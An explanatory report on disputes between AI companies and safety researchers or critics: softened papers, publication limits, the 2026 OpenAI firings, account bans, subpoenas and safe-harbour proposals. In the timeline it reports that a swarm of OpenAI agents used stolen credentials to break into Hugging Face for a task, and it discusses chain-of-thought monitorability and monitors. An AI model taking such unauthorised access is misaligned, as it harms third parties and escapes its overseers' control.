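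Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the third paper. One of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, later wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to BusinessLIVE, which also carried Reuters' report on his email, the lawyers had "concerns" changed to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They also cut references to Google technology and the finding that the AI had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had edited the paper thoroughly because it found legal terms used inaccurately.

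Google's explanation fits some of the edits. The lawyers also removed "breach", which has a legal meaning, and a company facing copyright claims has an obvious reason not to let its own scientists say it broke the law. But "concerns" is not a legal term, and replacing it with "considerations" makes the sentence less worrying without making it more accurate. Still, Google published the paper, and readers could learn from it that language models memorise and repeat private data.

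Dean conceded in February 2021 that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing", and he asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify it. Google also began testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

### OpenAI and research on the harms of AI

Former OpenAI employees describe similar pressure, but fewer documents support their accounts. Kokotajlo, who had risked his equity to stay free to criticise the company, described in August 2024 a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He did not name any paper that they had stopped. In its statement, OpenAI defended its safety record but did not address his claim about publication.

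Miles Brundage, who led the team advising OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left that October. Fortune (2024) reported that he too had found it hard to publish what he wanted while at the company. Fortune also reported that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, over a paper critical of the company. Toner worked at a university, so OpenAI had no power to review the paper before publication.

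When Brundage left, OpenAI split up his team and moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist. WIRED reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings on the economy, such as how many jobs AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Four sources told WIRED that at least two members of the economic research team had quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left for METR in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

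Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company releasing AI into the world also had to take responsibility for the results and work on solutions. His reply is consistent with Cunningham's complaint, because a researcher who must wait until the company has a solution may be unable to publish the problem for a long time. Cunningham's message is good evidence that he felt this pressure, since he wrote it for colleagues who knew the work. But no draft has become public to compare with a published version, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed a finding or only became more selective about what to study.

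### Google DeepMind and commercial secrecy

Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publishing research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It is the design behind nearly all large language models, and competitors such as OpenAI built their products on it.

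According to a summary by the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the changes let researchers find out early what they could publish, so they didn't waste effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

Commercial secrecy is a good explanation for delaying a paper that would help a competitor build a better model, and a six-month wait for such a paper would apply whether or not its findings were flattering. It is a much weaker explanation for delaying a paper that describes harm, because a rival learns little of commercial value from, for example, a forecast of job losses, unless the forecast rests on private data about how customers use the product. DeepMind's rules may cover both kinds of paper. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that the company blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models. "Sensitive"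 could mean a training method or an embarrassing weakness, and a reviewer who wants to block a paper about a weakness can cite the need to protect training methods.

### What can outsiders infer from a missing paper?

In most cases, outsiders can tell very little about whether a company blocked a paper. Researchers often abandon projects because the results are weak or somebody changes jobs, and an unpublished draft looks the same from outside whatever the reason. Confidentiality agreements discourage researchers from explaining what happened. Some researchers also avoid topics they expect to cause trouble, so they never write a draft. There are therefore probably more cases than the known ones, but nobody can say how many more.

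Companies can point to the critical work they do publish. Dean counted more than 200 Google papers on developing AI responsibly in the year before Gebru left, so the company had no general ban on the subject. But a count like this also includes papers that reviewers have softened. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 shows that it will publish some very bad news about its own models. However, Hugging Face could have revealed the break-in itself, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than it would with a result that only its own staff knew about.

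Drafts and reviewers' comments are much better evidence of company control than publication counts are. Carlini's published paper clearly describes a serious privacy problem, but it gives no sign that the authors had wanted to call the problem a danger.

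## Why have AI safety staff been dismissed, and what do the two sides say?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in a dispute largely about conversations with outside experts, which many safety researchers have as a required part of their job. The company says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. They say they worked in the way OpenAI expected at the time, and Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

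### From the Hugging Face break-in to the dismissals

The dispute developed over about four months in 2026:

- In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of its agents had used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task, as Chan reported. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently.
- In late August, METR published a detailed report on the break-in.
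- On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model and concerns about how well people could monitor it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- During September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).
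- By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed all three. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that day without naming them, and later added the names from anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).
- On 8 October, the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).
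- On 9 October, OpenAI replied with a public statement and a memo to staff.
- On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

### The search for a leak

OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began with the article about Astra. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can read this text, called the chain of thought, and may catch a model that is planning to cheat or do harm. If a model does more of its reasoning in internal computations that people can't read, developers have less to check. "Monitorability" is researchers' term for how easily this checking can be done.

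All three had worked on the problem since before they joined OpenAI, when they started a position paper about it with people from across the industry. At OpenAI, Korbak helped look for the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. Balesni worked on commitments by several AI companies to prevent further losses.

According to Free Press Journal, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Astra's design improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of design details and tried to find the source. It suspected the three of passing such details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The security team asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin, the team found chats with Greenblatt that used disappearing messages, a setting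 that deletes texts after a chosen time.

Using a setting that deletes messages is weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want it, but many people who care about security use it for all their messages. It also makes the dispute harder to settle, because OpenAI probably can't quote the deleted messages and the researchers probably can't produce them to show that they were harmless.

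Korbak and colleagues deny that they were The Information's source and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, since companies are unlikely to discuss unreleased designs with people they suspect of briefing reporters. But it addresses only the press leak, and a researcher could have told Greenblatt too much without speaking to a journalist.

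On that point, Constantin reports that the three deny more broadly that they ever shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They can hardly mean this literally, because METR could not have investigated the break-in without nonpublic information. Presumably they mean that they shared only what they were allowed to, in which case the dispute is about what OpenAI allowed.

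The company had other reasons to worry about secrets at the time. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That case is separate, but it might well have led the company to enforce its information rules more strictly against everyone. Staff could then have got into trouble for conduct that nobody had minded in the summer.

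### The accusation against each researcher

OpenAI has not published its allegations against each person. Most of what outsiders know about the allegations comes from reporters' anonymous sources and from the researchers themselves, who may have left out the details that make them look worst.

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. According to Forlini, he said that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave him, verbally but not in writing, was "the way I communicated with METR". He responded publicly that "talking to METR was my job".

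That answer is not enough, because by Korbak's own account OpenAI objected to how he talked to METR, not to his talking to METR at all. This could mean that he revealed more than his managers had approved, used a channel they hadn't approved, or something else. Korbak and colleagues gave a fuller answer in the letter, writing that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". They said that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood, and that close communication was essential for building trust with METR.

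OpenAI has not confirmed the reason Korbak says he heard. When it explained the dismissals to Forlini, it did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also did not deny that someone had given Korbak that reason. A dismissal letter stating the reason would at least have settled what OpenAI told him.

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. He also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but his defence concerns his work with other companies on monitorability. Free Press Journal quotes him as saying that OpenAI fired him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, and kept his managers informed. He also removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

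Much of this should be possible to check, since the board members and executives know whether they supported the work, and the shared materials may still exist. But the two sides could still disagree about whether a document was safe to share. For example, even if a proposal that companies avoid a certain kind of design contained no technical details, an expert might guess from it that OpenAI was working on such a design. Balesni could honestly think he had removed everything sensitive, while OpenAI, just as honestly, thought he had given away the most important part.

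Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. She said OpenAI dismissed her over a different kind of accusation, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

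If that account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to an accident she reported herself. OpenAI's records, which are not public, should show when she asked for the access to end, how many of the executive's emails she opened and when she reported the accident. The company's first statement mentioned policies on "accessing" information as well as handling it, which fits her case better than the other two.

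Korbak and colleagues also mention an accusation that they say OpenAI never raised with them. The three believe that rumours about a memo shared at board level rest on a mistaken assumption, but they do not say what the memo contained or what the assumption was.

### "Clear policies" or changing norms?

OpenAI has given the same general reason from the start. On 1 October it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It described a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also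 told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several violations.

An outsider can't tell from this whether somebody gave away a model design or arranged a meeting in the wrong app. OpenAI may have good reasons to be vague, since describing the information precisely could reveal it, and employers rarely discuss individual dismissals in public because they fear lawsuits. But a company with a weak case would have just as much reason to avoid details.

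OpenAI's claim of a pattern of violations is especially hard to answer because the company declines to say what it is referring to. Korbak and Wang have each responded to the one reason they say OpenAI gave them. If there were other violations, their explanations could be accurate and still leave out most of the company's case, but they can't easily prove that there were none.

It should be easier to establish whether the policies were clear. If OpenAI told Korbak in writing in July what he could tell METR, and through which channels, his defence is much weaker. If it wrote those rules only after METR had finished, the policies were not clear in his case. Doubt about when the rules were written helps Wang much less, because nobody disputes that an executive's email is private, and her defence is that she opened it by accident.

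The letter says the three worked "within the working norms of the time" and that Balesni acted within the company's "norms". But an employee can follow an office's norms and still break a written rule that everyone there ignores. Google's staff made a similar complaint when the company enforced its two-week review against Gebru. Both sides could therefore be right, if the three broke OpenAI's policies by doing what their colleagues had always done. It would then matter a great deal whether OpenAI had punished anyone outside the safety teams for the same thing, but the company has not said.

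### What the researchers asked for

The researchers did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations to OpenAI:

1. Keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman had committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it further for as long as safety depends on it.
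3. Publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. Even with formal access, an evaluator investigating an incident has to ask staff what went wrong, and it learns more if they answer frankly. Whoever replaces Korbak has a good reason to check every answer with a lawyer first, which would protect OpenAI's secrets but could make an investigation slower and less informative. Evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements, so telling them something carries less risk than telling a reporter, though the company still has an interest in deciding what they see.

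Korbak and colleagues also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Staff could become afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, so their safest course is to talk to outsiders as little as possible.

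But the three had already left when they described this fear, and their case looks stronger if their former colleagues are afraid. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularised a term Wang had coined. Those employees were evidently willing to state publicly how they thought their employer should develop AI. If far fewer people signed the next such petition, that would be better evidence of a chilling effect than the three's own account.

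### The response from Congress

Some critics called the dismissals retaliation as soon as the news broke. One campaigner, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), said Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". The public then knew almost nothing about what the three had done, so the reaction is better evidence of critics' distrust of OpenAI than of the company's reasons for the dismissals.

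Dozens of members of Congress, led by Greg Casar of Texas, had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August about recent security failures. Casar found both replies inadequate and wrote again on 2 September, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

In the letter of 29 October, Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Answers would fill most of the gaps in OpenAI's public account, but a letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, cannot force a company to reply.

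The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests down would put the release schedule at risk. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings.

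On the day of the October letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the break-in, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring. If executives rejected a sound warning, that was a serious failure, but it is not the same as punishing the people who gave it.

Casar and his colleagues called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". A researcher who tells an evaluator about a danger can be a whistleblower even when talking to evaluators is her job. But the three have not pointed to a specific warning that OpenAI wanted to stop. Their main complaint is that the company encouraged them to work with outsiders and then treated that work as misconduct. Whether the law protects people in this position is a separate question from whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

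### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

OpenAI had dismissed people for alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo about weak security, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team. The Information first reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. They followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what information the two were accused of leaking.

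Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. If his account of the security memo, which thezvi summarised, is also right, sharing the document got him into trouble, and the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned. That account rests on his own recollection of what OpenAI told him.

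Company politics may also have played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the dismissals as following an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had been involved in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Altman had returned to the board only in March 2024. The timing is as consistent with a genuine leak inquiry as with a political motive. Aschenbrenner's memo can't explain why OpenAI fired Izmailov at the same time.

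Aschenbrenner and Balesni both defend themselves by saying that the material they shared with people outside OpenAI contained nothing sensitive. The surest way to test this is to read the material. If Aschenbrenner is right about his brainstorming document, OpenAI would lose nothing by publishing it.

### Ryan Beiermeister, 2026

OpenAI fired Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company fired her for allegedly discriminating against a male employee because of his sex, not for disclosing secrets. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported the case in February, while OpenAI was preparing to introduce the feature, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

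Beiermeister called the allegation of discrimination "absolutely false". Landymore reported for Futurism that OpenAI denied her departure was related to concerns she had raised there. In the statement he quotes from Beiermeister, she gives no other reason for her dismissal. The suggestion that she was dismissed for her objections comes from the order of events and the way the press told the story.

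OpenAI also praised her in its statement, although it had just fired her for discrimination. Companies are often polite about people they dismiss, partly because an angry former executive is more likely to sue, so the praise is little help in judging the accusation.

A discrimination complaint normally involves a complainant, a file and perhaps witnesses. OpenAI may therefore have better evidence here than in the disputes over information, but it also has a better reason to keep that evidence private, since the male employee did not choose to join a public argument. The date of his complaint would be useful even without the rest of the file. If he complained before Beiermeister began to object to adult mode, it would be hard to argue that somebody invented the complaint to punish her.

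### What the two sides agree on

Companies pay safety and policy staff to raise concerns, and they do so all the time. Almost any dismissal will therefore come soon after a warning, whatever the real reason, so the timing proves little. The agreed facts and surviving documents are more useful, both in the OpenAI cases and in those of Gebru and Mitchell, whose employment Google ended in 2020 and 2021 respectively.

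| Person | Concern raised | Time to dismissal | Company's reason | Employee's account | Undisputed | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak (OpenAI, 2026) | Falling monitorability | About five weeks after METR's report | Broke rules on sensitive information | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job | He was METR's technical contact | The researchers' letter and both sides' statements; no written reason |
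| Balesni (OpenAI, 2026) | Loss of monitorability across the industry | About a month after the Astra article | Broke rules on sensitive information | He put safety first and talked "too much" to outside safety groups | He shared some material outside OpenAI | The letter and both sides' statements; not the material |
| Wang (OpenAI, 2026) | Pace of AI development | Unclear | Broke rules on sensitive information; by her account, accessed an executive's email | She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it | She had access to the executive's email | The letter and both sides' statements; no access records |
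| Aschenbrenner (OpenAI, 2024) | Weak security, in a memo to the board | Unclear; he says a formal warning came first | Leaked information | The document was harmless, and the memo turned a warning into a dismissal | He shared a document with outside researchers | His interview and press reports |
| Beiermeister (OpenAI, 2026) | "Adult mode" in ChatGPT | Unclear; dismissed in early January after a leave of absence | Sex discrimination | The allegation is false | She opposed adult mode | Both sides' statements and press reports; no complaint file |
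| Gebru (Google, 2020) | Risks of large language models | Days after she contested the order to retract her paper | She resigned, and a message she sent was unfit for a manager | Google fired her | She set conditions; Google refused them and chose the date | Emails and the published paper |
| Mitchell (Google, 2021) | Google's treatment of Gebru | Less than three months after Gebru's exit | Took confidential files | She was raising concerns about discrimination | She used software to search her emails | Both sides' statements; not the files |

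## How can AI companies act against critics outside the company?

An AI company may control something that an outside critic needs. For example, researchers usually test AI models through accounts that the developer can close. A company can also make a legal demand for a campaign group's records, which can cost the group money and expose its sources.

### Why researchers depend on accounts

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers of leading AI models largely decide who can study them, because users need an account and nobody else sees the answers they get. By contrast, people can use a search engine without signing in, and many posts on social networks are visible to everyone. Meta's Llama 2 was easier to study because researchers could download its weights and test it on their own computers. But Meta's licence ended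 the right to use the model if its output became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property.

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its model, such as generating hate speech. The terms of service make that list binding, so the company can close an account or sue over a violation. Safety researchers often have to break this policy, because they can't find out whether a model will produce forbidden material without trying to make it do so. Longpre and colleagues looked at seven companies in early 2024 and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

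A researcher who loses an account may also be unable to do her other work. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder tests to stay out of trouble, or who share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They based this on informal conversations among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who decided not to do safety research at all, so it can't show how many people the terms of service have deterred.

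### Terms that catch honest research

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such terms rule out independent research on how easily guardrails fail, even though the public has good reason to want it.

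Some terms affect research that doesn't test safeguards. OpenAI required its approval for uses connected with national security or intelligence, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to an application process. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, a common subject in psychology.

Limits on automated queries also make chatbots harder to test. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a serious test may need thousands of queries. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on chatbots that give health advice, describes how terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restrict large tests in a browser. Researchers who follow these rules can send questions through an API, a connection meant for software, but it may lack the memory features and safety layers that ordinary users get, so they may be testing a different product from the one patients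 use.

Companies have good reasons for these rules. Some people bypass guardrails to get help with crimes, and a flood of automated queries can disrupt a service. A company may be unable to tell a researcher's queries from a criminal's. But the rules also give a company an easy justification for cutting off a researcher whose results embarrass it.

Researchers also risk being sued. Longpre and colleagues name two American laws that companies might use: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on getting around technical protections. OpenAI made a similar argument when the New York Times sued it over copyright, alleging that the paper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.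 That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover all AI research, as a lawyer at the security company HackerOne explained in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

### Account closures at Midjourney and Google

In December 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, could produce images that closely resembled copyrighted films. When he said so publicly, Midjourney banned him and wiped his account, according to DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023). Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, wrote that the company retaliated the same day. The following month, Marcus and Southen published more examples in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, with recognisable actors and characters from films, television and video games. Longpre and colleagues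 report that Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or justification. A user in that position loses hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and can't easily open a new account, because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

Midjourney then added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban. The first ban came before this change, so Midjourney can't have based it on the new wording.

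Most of the evidence comes from Southen and people who have written with him. He co-wrote the January article with Marcus and the paper with Longpre and colleagues. Midjourney might have banned him for repeatedly generating copyrighted characters, which it could reasonably want to stop any user from doing. The speed of the first ban doesn't rule this out, because Southen made the images and posted about them at about the same time. It would help to know whether Midjourney also banned users who made similar images but didn't post about them.

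A second Midjourney user, Tim Boucher, lost his account after he revealed that the company's content filter was letting through unrequested nude images. The Daily Dot reported that, according to Boucher, Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about the flaw appeared on 1 February. Boucher was an outside researcher with an ordinary account, though The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* calls him a whistleblower. The Debrief's journalists had reproduced the problem themselves. If Midjourney left their accounts open, that would suggest it deleted Boucher's because of his criticism and not because of the images.

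The order of events suggests that Google's suspension of Mark Russo in 2025 was not retaliation, though it may look like it. Russo, an independent developer, was building an app to detect nudity and wanted to test it on NudeNet, a public dataset of more than 700,000 images. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he unpacked the dataset into his Google Drive, and Google suspended him on 31 July for "inappropriate material". He reported the dataset to child protection organisations only after the suspension. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that it contained images of child sexual abuse, and the site hosting the dataset removed it.

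Russo lost 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps. He appealed the same day and explained where the images had come from, but Google rejected that appeal and a second one. It restored his account only after 404 Media asked about the case, months after the suspension. Google conceded that its reviewers should have recognised the upload as "non-malicious". It had good reason to act on the images, which were illegal, but it should have let Russo back in after he explained them.

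Another Google suspension ended faster because it attracted more attention. On 28 November 2026, a developer posted that Google had banned his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, one of its AI products. By the next evening, Google had called the ban "a mistake on our part" and blamed its systems for catching hijacked accounts, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). Google added that users who misused Antigravity or its Gemini models would first get a warning and then lose access only to that service. If Google keeps to this, a researcher who breaks the rules while testing Gemini won't also lose her email.

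The Midjourney bans are the clearest public examples of an AI company closing a critic's account, since neither Google suspension followed criticism of the company. Southen's findings were about copyright, Boucher's about a content filter, and Russo's about illegal images in a dataset. None of these cases concerned the fear that AI could escape human control. Longpre and colleagues say they also know of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check the companies' reasons or tell whether any of that work concerned more serious dangers.

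### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left it, and later sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI (2025) countersued, accusing him of a "relentless" campaign to damage it. In August 2025 a judge ruled that Musk must face the counterclaims, which covered his public statements and what OpenAI called a "sham bid" for the company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk’s lawyers try to stop OpenAI from obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025).

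OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were behind some of the groups opposing its restructuring. It sent those groups subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony. In American federal courts, the lawyers in a case can issue subpoenas to outsiders without asking the judge first.

On 19 August a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group, and when and how much each donor had given. It also demanded documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. According to The Decoder, these included communications with journalists.

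Those files were sensitive because the Midas Project had spoken in confidence with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company. If Johnston had handed over everything, OpenAI could have learned which former employees had talked to him.

At least seven nonprofits have said they received subpoenas from OpenAI. One was Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53. OpenAI asked it for all documents and communications about that law or its "potential impact on OpenAI". The company reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed.

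Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. Kwon said the other groups also appeared to oppose it and might have had Musk's backing. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments, but Field writes that the company fought the bill publicly. The Decoder reported that the groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

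OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had paid a group that took his side in court. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded that question, though he noted that the Midas Project's tax filing showed less than $75,000 in income the year before. Kwon's explanation is a much weaker justification for the demands about legislation. Encode's messages about SB 53 might have contained evidence of a secret alliance with Musk, but OpenAI could have looked for that evidence by requesting only messages to and from Musk's people. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit at all. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

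Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life in a thread that thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech".

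The subpoenas did not silence either group. Both told the press about them, and the Midas Project made its SB 53 accusation only months later. Any chilling effect is more likely among groups that had not yet criticised OpenAI and could not count on free lawyers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2026 that the subpoenas had helped unsettle nonprofit leaders. That is some evidence of such an effect, though it doesn't show that anyone dropped a criticism. Some OpenAI staff also objected to the subpoenas. Achiam, who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

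The court was sceptical of OpenAI's wider search for evidence. Field reports that in August 2025 a judge who had allowed the company to investigate Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing the scope of OpenAI's requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by the end of the month a magistrate judge had blocked further inquiries into the bid and any role Meta had played in it, at least for the time being. None of these decisions settled what a particular nonprofit had to hand over. OpenAI subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute, another critic, on 2 October. By then, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Musk lost his case in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict did not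 decide whether the subpoenas were justified.

### A safe harbour for good-faith research

Longpre and colleagues wrote the detailed case for the safe harbour that researchers requested in their March 2024 letter. They ask AI companies to make two promises:

- **Legal safe harbour:** the company will not sue researchers who follow its rules for testing and for reporting flaws, and it waives the terms of service that would otherwise forbid their work.
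- **Technical safe harbour:** the company will make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, will offer a transparent appeal, and will restore any account that it closed over good-faith research.

Researchers would qualify based on how they behaved, regardless of who employed them. They would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Southen posted his findings at once, so he might have failed the last condition unless he had already told Midjourney about them privately.

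Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that power for themselves in the narrower safe harbours they already offered for security research.

A criminal could pretend to be a researcher to get legal protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would apply only to people who could later show that they had followed the rules, so everyone else would face the same legal risk as before. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the person has acted, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that waits for proof may leave a dangerous user with access to its model.

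To deal with this, they suggest letting universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. They concede that companies could undermine the arrangement by accepting only a few partners. A company unwilling to share the decision could instead offer independently reviewed appeals, but the researcher would have no access while she waits, and Russo's case shows how long the wait can be.

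A company's promise also can't protect anyone from prosecution. This matters for tests involving illegal images, because in some places it may be a crime to generate them even for research. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, provide safe harbours of their own.

Safe harbours built around reporting flaws don't suit all research. A psychologist who uses a model to study emotions may have no flaw to report. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms of service, which would permit genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight.

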